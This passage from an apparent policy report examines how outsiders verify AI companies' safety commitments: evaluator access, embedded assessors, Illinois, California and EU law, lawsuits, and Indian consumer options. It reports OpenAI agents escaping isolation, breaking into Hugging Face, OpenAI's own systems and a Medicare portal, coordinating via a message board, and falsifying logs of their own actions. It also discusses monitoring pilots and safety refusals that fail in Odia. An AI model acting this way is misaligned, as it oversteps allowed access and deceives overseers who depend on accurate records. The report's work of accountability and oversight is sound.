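| Public product | The same chatbot as any customer | "Our chatbot refuses to write scam messages in Marathi" |
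| Special model access | Unreleased versions, or versions without the usual safeguards | "This model can't help a novice make a biological weapon" |
| Internal records | Logs, code, training data and full test results | "We ran every test in our framework before deciding to release" |
| Staff | Interviews with the people who did the work | "Our safety team can delay a launch" |

Special model access is necessary because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a chatbot refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, a customer can't tell whether the model could answer it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

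Early access also helps testers understand how a product works. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI later found two security flaws in the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought that attackers couldn't use either flaw, but after more work they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time.

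Outside testers often have little time. According to dates the blogger miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days. The UK institute received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a week before its launch.

More time with the model would not solve everything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Internal records help because they show what a model did in actual use. Interviews can reveal whether managers overruled the safety team the last time it asked for a delay, which a published policy is unlikely to mention.

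Testing the public product remains important even with deeper access. A customer in Pune could discover in an afternoon that the chatbot customers use has weaker safeguards than the version in the company's records, a difference that someone studying those records for months could miss.

### Who pays, who asks and who publishes?

A checker with good access to a company may still not be independent of it. Independence depends on who pays for the work, who chooses the questions and who decides what is published.

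METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, doesn't take payment from companies for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models for its experiments. Accenture, a consulting firm, has much closer ties to Anthropic, the company it will assess. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first *embedded evaluator*, an outside organisation whose staff work inside an AI company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

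Faculty may do an honest job, but a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

Whoever chooses the questions for an investigation can steer it away from the worst problems, even if the investigators are honest. A company might let outsiders spend a month examining its filters for biology questions while nobody examines its cybersecurity controls. The resulting report could be accurate and still leave readers too confident in the company's safeguards.

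The most open conflict has been over what evaluators may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources as saying that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic answered that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

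A company that has the right to approve an evaluator's report can block it. Letting the company redact parts of the report is less harmful, as long as the evaluator can tell readers that something important is missing.

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They found several flaws, and OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pilot probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but it gave outsiders little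 they could use to judge how good it now is.

### What did METR's investigation at OpenAI settle?

The most revealing outside check so far followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the AI agents had done and why. They published their findings on 26 August.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of the records they evaluated.

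The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed that reason for the attack.

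The investigators might have missed much of this if they had kept to the original plan of two days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and on the last visit provided 1,196 transcripts, found through a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article The Indian Express ran as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the team understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there.

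Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not withheld the transcripts of a large group of agents, but it isn't proof, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

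Several large questions were outside the agreed scope:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good

The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that was out of scope too. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told The New York Times that this break-in was probably more important for understanding how severe the incident was.

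The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. They had too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice. Wijk called their analysis "very credulous" because it often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators stand by those conclusions, but they disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

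They deserve credit for admitting this, but good character can't fix the problem, because an evaluator that needs a company's invitation has to consider whether its findings could keep it from being invited back.

### Are embedded evaluators a stronger check?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. An evaluator permanently based at a company with that access wouldn't need a new invitation after each incident.

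On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its promise of independent assessment under the White House accord. The table gives their terms, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
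| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run at first; a second assessment is not final |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that are only for internal use |
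| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

This access is more than outsiders usually get. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI while its staff were using them, which nobody could learn from using a public chatbot. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding makes it look bad.

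The assessors have less access than an employee, though. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with a serious worry about a manager is unlikely to get in touch under that rule.

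Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the assessors published support the criticism. OpenAI told NPR in response that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

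As thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the biggest gap for anyone who wants to know whether companies keep their promises. OpenAI could fill it fairly easily by letting one assessor compare its framework with the records of a single release, including the advisory group's recommendation and what management did with it.

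### What will Illinois require?

Illinois will soon require something close to that comparison. In July 2026, a law called SB 315 made it the first American state to order independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the similar laws in California and New York require no such audit.

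The auditor must have technical expertise and, according to the software vendor Carahsoft, no financial interest in the developer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer complied, according to DLA Piper (2026). A summary and a redacted version of the report become public within 30 days, and state officials also receive them.

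The developer still picks its auditor. But the law specifies what the auditor must examine and requires publication, so the developer can't exclude difficult questions or withhold a bad report.

The audit's main weakness is that it checks whether the developer followed a framework the developer wrote. A company that promises three easy tests and runs all three should pass. The American chemical industry's auditors had the same problem. Still, the audit should catch a company that promises ten tests and runs only six. Outsiders currently have almost no way of discovering this.

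### Could India's AI Safety Institute check these claims?

IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced in January 2025 that the institute would have a central hub, with universities, research bodies and private companies as partners taking on projects. A government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described the same hub-and-spoke model in March 2026 and reported that tools and frameworks were in development. It is hard to tell how much of the institute is running, because officials later said the government was still considering such an institute.

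The hub-and-spoke model suits a country with so many languages, since a university in Bhubaneswar can test models in Odia better than a central office in Delhi. But it creates a conflict of interest if a private partner helps to design tests for its own products. The institute could address this by excluding companies from any project that assesses them or their competitors.

The institute's funding is harder to judge because the budget figures cover the whole IndiaAI Mission, including computing capacity and training. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the mission in 2026–27. The government had budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the year before, then cut that to ₹800 crore. For comparison, METR's team used about $400,000 (more than ₹3 crore) worth of OpenAI's models in six days.

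To judge whether the institute could verify a foreign company's claims, people need to know the institute's own budget, how many of its staff can run tests, what results it has published, and which companies let it test models before release. People cannot learn any of this from the plan for a hub or the Mission's total budget, but MeitY could provide it all on one page.

Whether an outside body can verify a company's claims depends mainly on its access to the company's models. The American and British institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI has described as part of its collaboration with allied governments. Without a similar agreement, India's institute would have to use the public product, though it could still do useful work, particularly on languages.

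### Why aren't tests in English enough?

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples. If most of these are in English, the model may answer a dangerous request in Odia that it would refuse in English. Indian users also mix languages and often write Hindi in Latin letters, so a careful test has to include prompts written in these ways.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 98 of 100 requests for scam messages in English and 80 of the same 100 in Odia. It then helps with ten times as many requests in Odia (20) as in English (2). If it also refuses 98 percent in eight other languages, the company can truthfully publish an average of about 96 percent across all ten. Companies should therefore publish the result for each language.

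Translated tests can also miss local dangers, such as scam messages about UPI refunds.

Grading is difficult too. Testers often use another AI model to judge thousands of answers. If this grader handles Odia poorly, it may count an answer as a refusal because the first line is a polite warning, and miss the scam message underneath. The chatbot would then appear safer in languages the grader handles poorly. To catch such errors, fluent speakers need to grade a sample of the answers and compare their grades with the model's.

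Safety institutes can share this work by testing jointly. They would agree on a set of requests, have native speakers adapt them, and run them on the same version of a model with the same settings. Otherwise a difference between the Odia and Malay results might only mean that one institute tested an older model. India could contribute speakers of its languages, and an institute with access to unreleased models could run the same requests on them.

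### What are the objections to outside checks?

The companies worry most that an evaluator will take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that they have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The New York Times that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

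Her comparison shows that access is possible, but it doesn't show that secrecy is harmless, because the information a company considers secret can be what outsiders need to judge the risk. Giving the full evidence to an auditor and a redacted report to the public is a reasonable compromise, provided the auditor can state whether the redactions hide anything important.

Security is a better objection to giving outside evaluators access to models. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had compromised a machine used by one of its researchers and stolen a key that gave access to an AI company's models. METR and its security consultant found no damage beyond the theft of that key. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits during cybersecurity tests run by two of its outside partners.

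Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises with its devices, as they did in the monitoring pilot, but they lose time. The Hugging Face investigators could read the logs only at OpenAI's offices, and stayed until ten each night to get through them. Security is also not a reason to keep all tests inside the companies, because OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

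Audits would be expensive for small firms, so Illinois limits them to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026). Start-ups dispute that such limits spare them higher compliance costs, according to Lawfare, possibly because a large customer may ask all its suppliers for paperwork that the law requires only from the biggest ones. But an outside test of a public chatbot costs its developer very little, so India could include small firms in language tests without making them hire auditors.

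The shortage of auditors will be the hardest problem to solve quickly. METR alone worked on the monitoring pilot and the Hugging Face investigation, is one of OpenAI's four new assessors, and is investigating incidents at Anthropic. If companies stop evaluators from working for their rivals, even fewer will be available. Evaluation methods are also immature. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively.

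Some checks don't need these specialists. An ordinary auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, when it ran them, and who approved the release. Language tests need fluent speakers more than machine learning experts, and a university that can recruit Santali speakers could start testing public chatbots now.

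## What happens when a company breaks a commitment?

When someone finds that a company hasn't done what it promised, the first argument is usually about whether that counts as a breach. Suppose a developer promised to publish a safety report with every major model it releases. If it never publishes the report, that is a breach. If it publishes the report three weeks after the model, it has kept the promise late. If it says the promise doesn't cover the model because it is only a "preview", it is reinterpreting the promise. If it announces before the release that it will stop publishing such reports, it has openly withdrawn from the commitment.

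If a company is going to do less than it promised, withdrawing the commitment openly is the most honest course, because customers and officials find out in time to react. But critics then have no commitment to enforce. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), experts could only ask Anthropic to restore its pause pledge. Reinterpreting a commitment is harder to deal with, because the company keeps the promise on its website and continues to claim it has kept it.

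### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat competing models by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. It didn't publish a model card, Google's name for a system card, with the model. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April. It was six pages long and didn't mention outside testing, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline from a group that campaigns to pause advanced AI development. Twelve days later Google added that outsiders had tested the model, but didn't name them.

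Two of the pledges Google had signed covered such reports. In the 2023 White House commitments, it had promised to publish reports on significant new models. According to Fortune (2025), companies had promised in Seoul to disclose what their models can do and which uses are inappropriate. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate" and that a fuller report would come with the final version of the model.

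Neither promise includes a deadline, so Google can argue that a report published three weeks after the model still keeps both. Even PauseAI accused Google only of violating the "spirit" of a Seoul commitment through the delay. But PauseAI also alleged that Google had explicitly broken another Seoul promise, to disclose whether outsiders such as governments took part in testing. Google did not state in any of the reports it published up to June whether any government had taken part.

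Google's argument about the final version is weak. Anyone could use the preview, and calling a model a preview doesn't make it less able to help someone build a weapon. If the label postponed the duty to report, a company could avoid reporting on its best model for a year by keeping it in preview. Google also couldn't easily claim that the model was too minor for the White House commitments, because it had just advertised the model as ahead of everyone else's.

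A better objection is that release day is too late a deadline, since a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, but that is a reason to report earlier.

Google faced no penalty. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused it in an open letter of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked for a timetable for future reports, according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. It also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after the release. The pressure therefore brought out a fact missing from Google's reports, though five months late. Google did deliver the report, but late, and defended the delay with a generous reading of its promise. Its silence about government testing came closer to a breach.

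### xAI's missed date

xAI's promise is easier to judge because it had a date. The Seoul signatories were due to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from at least ten other developers by that March. xAI published only a draft, and gave itself until 10 May to finish it.

xAI also missed its second deadline and gave no public explanation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed, and Wiggers (2025) reported it three days later in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. xAI could have argued that a draft framework was enough to meet the Seoul commitments, but that would hardly excuse missing a deadline it had set itself. It published a framework later that year.

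The delay seems to have had no consequences for xAI beyond some critical articles. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, again without a safety report, and published a model card only the following month. Also in July, the US Defense Department awarded xAI and three competitors contracts worth up to $200 million each. A buyer of that size could have made a finished safety framework a condition of the contract.

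### When can a broken promise lead to court?

A voluntary commitment can create liability if it misleads customers or investors, if it becomes part of a contract, or if a statute requires the company to follow its own policy.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

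Suppose a developer's website states, "We test every model for biological risks before release." If the company skips the tests but leaves the statement up, the FTC could take action against it. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company removed the statement and told its customers before skipping the tests. A vague statement such as "We take safety seriously" probably wouldn't support a case at all.

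A first offence of this kind normally brings an order to stop, and heavy fines come only if the company breaks the order. In the best-known example, Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency alleged that it had falsely told users they could keep their information private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order. The FTC has also acted against false claims about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer, had to pay $193,000 in 2025, but that case was about how well the product worked, not about a safety pledge.

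The FTC's current investigation may go further. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*) and confirmed it on 30 September. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Asking for both suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies advertised with what they did. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and it does not seem to have announced a finding since.

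The same law could give even the White House accord some legal force. If a signatory told customers that an external auditor checks its controls but had never hired one, the FTC could treat the statement like any other false claim.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

American states have moved faster than the FTC. On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Iowa and Arizona, filed separate suits alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT is, especially for children. They are seeking civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had added protections for young users.

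California's suit, filed on 16 November, bears more directly on frontier safety commitments because it concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Other states had made a similar complaint in August, when the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote on their behalf that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated.

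Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

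Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show that the public was likely to be misled. It doesn't have to find a customer who read the assurances and relied on them, which makes the deception claim easier to prove. OpenAI can argue that it had warned about the risks of AI cyberattacks for years, so nobody should have thought its tests were free of danger. That argument has some force, but warning people about a risk is different from assuring them that someone is monitoring it.

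### Why didn't California use its AI law?

California's law for frontier developers, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, put it into practice and review it every year. The developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the required documents or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The same penalty applies if it doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

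The company still writes the rules, but it now faces consequences for ignoring them. It can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the aim as letting companies design their own safety practices, and giving public bodies the power to verify them, to generate evidence about risks that lawmakers can use later.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53, California's first AI safety law. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. "Catastrophic" risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in fell far short of either threshold. OpenAI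 has since asked California to require monitoring for this kind of incident during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Bonta therefore relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which don't depend on how many people an incident kills. Other state attorneys general who have sued AI companies have also generally relied on broad consumer protection law, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

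New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) advises companies to make sure their public claims about AI, which would include any safety charter, match their documented practices.

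### What does the European code add?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce severe risks. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for these developers to show that they comply with the law. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and still has the same legal duties.

A signatory that departs from the code loses its easiest proof of compliance, and the European Commission can investigate whether it broke the Act. The Commission can't fine a signatory merely for departing from the code, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine these developers for breaking the Act. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. A Californian court would have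 to find well over a thousand violations to impose a similar sum.

The code also addresses the dispute between Google and its critics by normally requiring signatories to send a safety report to the Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The public may still have to wait for the report, because it goes to officials.

As of the end of November 2026, no frontier developer seems to have paid a penalty for breaking a voluntary safety commitment. Several of the legal tools are new, and none of the main cases has reached a decision.

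| Law | In force? | What a company risks | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal ban on deceptive practices | Yes | An order, then fines for breaking it | FTC investigation open; no finding announced |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Yes | Court orders and loss of profits | Suit against OpenAI undecided |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
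| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None possible yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | No known fine |

### Investors and contracts

Shareholders may have a claim that customers lack. Under American securities law, an investor can sue over a false statement if a reasonable investor would have considered it important, the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and the investor lost money when the truth came out. If Google's parent company told shareholders that it applies its safety framework to every frontier model but skipped one, and its shares fell 6 percent when a newspaper reported it, investors would at least have a specific statement to sue over. Courts usually dismiss claims about general statements such as "we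 are committed to responsible AI".

In 2024 the US securities regulator fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. India's securities regulator can also punish misleading statements that affect trading in shares, but this power is more useful against a company listed in India, such as Infosys, than against Google.

Contract law is less useful to ordinary users than to large customers, who can copy a company's promise into their own contracts. When someone in Pune opens a ChatGPT account, a pledge made to a president isn't part of the contract, and the terms of service may exclude promises made elsewhere.

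### What could an Indian customer do?

India has no equivalent of SB 53, but its Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers much of the same conduct as American deception law. Under the Act, an advertisement is misleading if it falsely describes a product or service, or is likely to mislead consumers about its quality. The definition of an advertisement includes statements on websites, so a safety charter on a company blog could well qualify. Promoting a service by falsely claiming that it meets a particular standard is an unfair trade practice.

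The Central Consumer Protection Authority, a government regulator, can order a company to withdraw or correct a misleading advertisement and fine it up to ₹1 million, or ₹5 million for a repeat offence. In August 2025 it fined Rapido, a ride-hailing company, ₹1 million over advertisements that promised an auto-rickshaw within five minutes or ₹50. Customers were actually given "up to" ₹50 in credits that they could spend only on more rides. Rapido had made the promise voluntarily, but the authority could compare it with what customers got.

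One provision that could be especially useful for AI requires a company that guarantees how well a product performs to have tested it adequately, and to prove that it did. A company that guaranteed its AI phone blocks 99 percent of scam calls in Hindi would therefore have to show its tests, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. The provision mentions only products and goods, so a chatbot developer would probably argue that it sells a service.

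### Suppose a fraud warning doesn't work

Imagine that Company Y runs a payment app and publishes a safety charter for India that includes this sentence: "We warn you before any payment to an account that police have flagged for fraud." For three months, a software fault stops the warnings for accounts at two banks. During that time Meera, a customer in Nagpur, sends ₹80,000 to a flagged account and sees no warning.

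To get compensation from a consumer commission, the tribunal that hears such complaints, she would have to prove several things.

1. **She is a consumer.** The Act excludes services that are free of charge. If Meera pays a monthly fee, this is easy. If the app is free, Company Y will argue that she has no case, and this may be its best defence.
2. **The company made the claim to promote its service.** She should keep a dated copy of the charter, because Company Y can edit the page.
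3. **The claim was false.** She needs evidence that police had flagged the account before she paid and that the app gave no warning. Company Y holds the logs, but the commission can order it to produce them.
4. **The failure caused her loss.** Company Y will say that she would have paid anyway. If its own figures show that seven in ten people cancel after a warning, she probably wins this point. If the figure is two in ten, she probably doesn't.
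5. **How much she lost.** She would have to deduct anything that the bank recovered.

She also has to complain within two years. She would not have to prove that Company Y intended to mislead her.

If the charter instead said "We are committed to protecting Indians from fraud," Meera's loss would be the same, but she could no longer show that the claim was false. If the false claim were a statistic, such as 60 million blocked installations when the true number is 40 million, it would not have caused her to lose ₹80,000. The consumer authority could still act, because it protects consumers as a group and doesn't need proof that a particular person lost money.

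Its fine would hardly matter to a large company, though. In the earlier example of a company that could save ₹50 million by skipping language tests, a fine of ₹1 million wouldn't change the decision even if the company were certain to be caught. A joint complaint could change it, because if 10,000 customers had each lost ₹80,000 in the same way, their claims would come to ₹800 million.

### Government buyers and regulators

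A government buyer has an easier task than Meera because it can require evidence in the contract. A state health department could require a chatbot supplier to test its model in Malayalam every quarter, hand over the results, and lose a tenth of the fee for every quarter it misses. The department wouldn't have to prove that anyone was deceived or harmed. Indian procurement rules also let a public buyer exclude a bidder for up to two years for misrepresentation, so a company that lied about its safety tests in a bid could lose more than that one contract.

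Sector regulators have a similar advantage over the firms they supervise. If a bank falsely told customers that it checks every automated loan refusal by hand, the Reserve Bank could demand the records and order a correction before any customer sued. An investment adviser that misdescribed its AI to clients would have to answer to the securities regulator. A developer like OpenAI has no such supervisor in India, so a regulator can usually reach it only through the bank or telecom company that buys its model.

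### What did Australian MPs get out of OpenAI?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed statistics that weren't public. OpenAI learned of this in August. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any personal health records.

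OpenAI did not clearly break a commitment here, because none of its pledges set a deadline for telling victims. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had been trying "to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The committee could not fine OpenAI, but in one hearing it got Kwon to apologise and say that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. This was probably his most useful admission, because it showed that the government's own security had missed the intrusion and that the government depended on the company to report it.

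Kwon also promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately, even with incomplete information, and review its agents' activity back to November 2025. He supported a legal duty to report such incidents. OpenAI had already shown some sign of better conduct. The week before, it had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, compared with weeks in the Medicare case.

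The hearing was limited because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to come and the MPs couldn't check what the companies told them. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further Australian incidents, and Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found none of its own. OpenAI may also have found it easier to apologise because the MPs couldn't punish it. In California, where it faced an investigation that led to a lawsuit, Bonta's office complained that the company had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Australia may still penalise OpenAI, because the government is considering whether the breach was illegal.

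MeitY's Guidelines list committee hearings among the ways to hold companies to their promises. But committees of India's lower house normally take evidence in private, so the public would have to wait for a report to learn what an executive had admitted. India's six-hour deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In would have helped in the Medicare case. The rule clearly applies to an organisation that discovers an intruder in its own systems. It is less clear whether it also binds a foreign developer whose agent was the intruder, and MeitY could settle that before a similar incident affects an Indian portal.

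## How much leverage do fast-growing markets have?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and test their best models outside India, so Indian officials can't inspect or delay a training run. But they can make a company's access to Indian users, public contracts or land to build on depend on how it behaves. A company will usually agree to a demand if it would lose less by agreeing than by refusing. Handing over an existing report takes almost no effort, while retraining a model for one country could cost more than the company earns there.

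### What can India offer or withhold?

India's most obvious asset is its users. OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there in February. Altman has since confirmed that India has more users than the United States, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes India ChatGPT's Biggest Market?*

The current number of weekly ChatGPT users in India is unclear. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said the audience had doubled since January but gave no totals (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*). Another executive, Vijaye Raji, said in October that it had doubled in a year (Abrar, 2026, *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji*). Both can be right only if the number hardly grew in late 2025, so one of them was probably being imprecise. If the January figure was close to 100 million,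 India now has about 200 million weekly users, a sixth of the 1.2 billion people Raji says OpenAI's products reach each week.

A country can have many users but bring in little revenue. Singh described turning users into subscribers as a challenge, and didn't say how many Indians pay. Suppose two countries have 200 million users each. In one, 2 percent pay $5 a month, which comes to $240 million a year. In the other, 10 percent pay $20 a month, which comes to $4.8 billion a year. A threat from the second country would worry a company far more.

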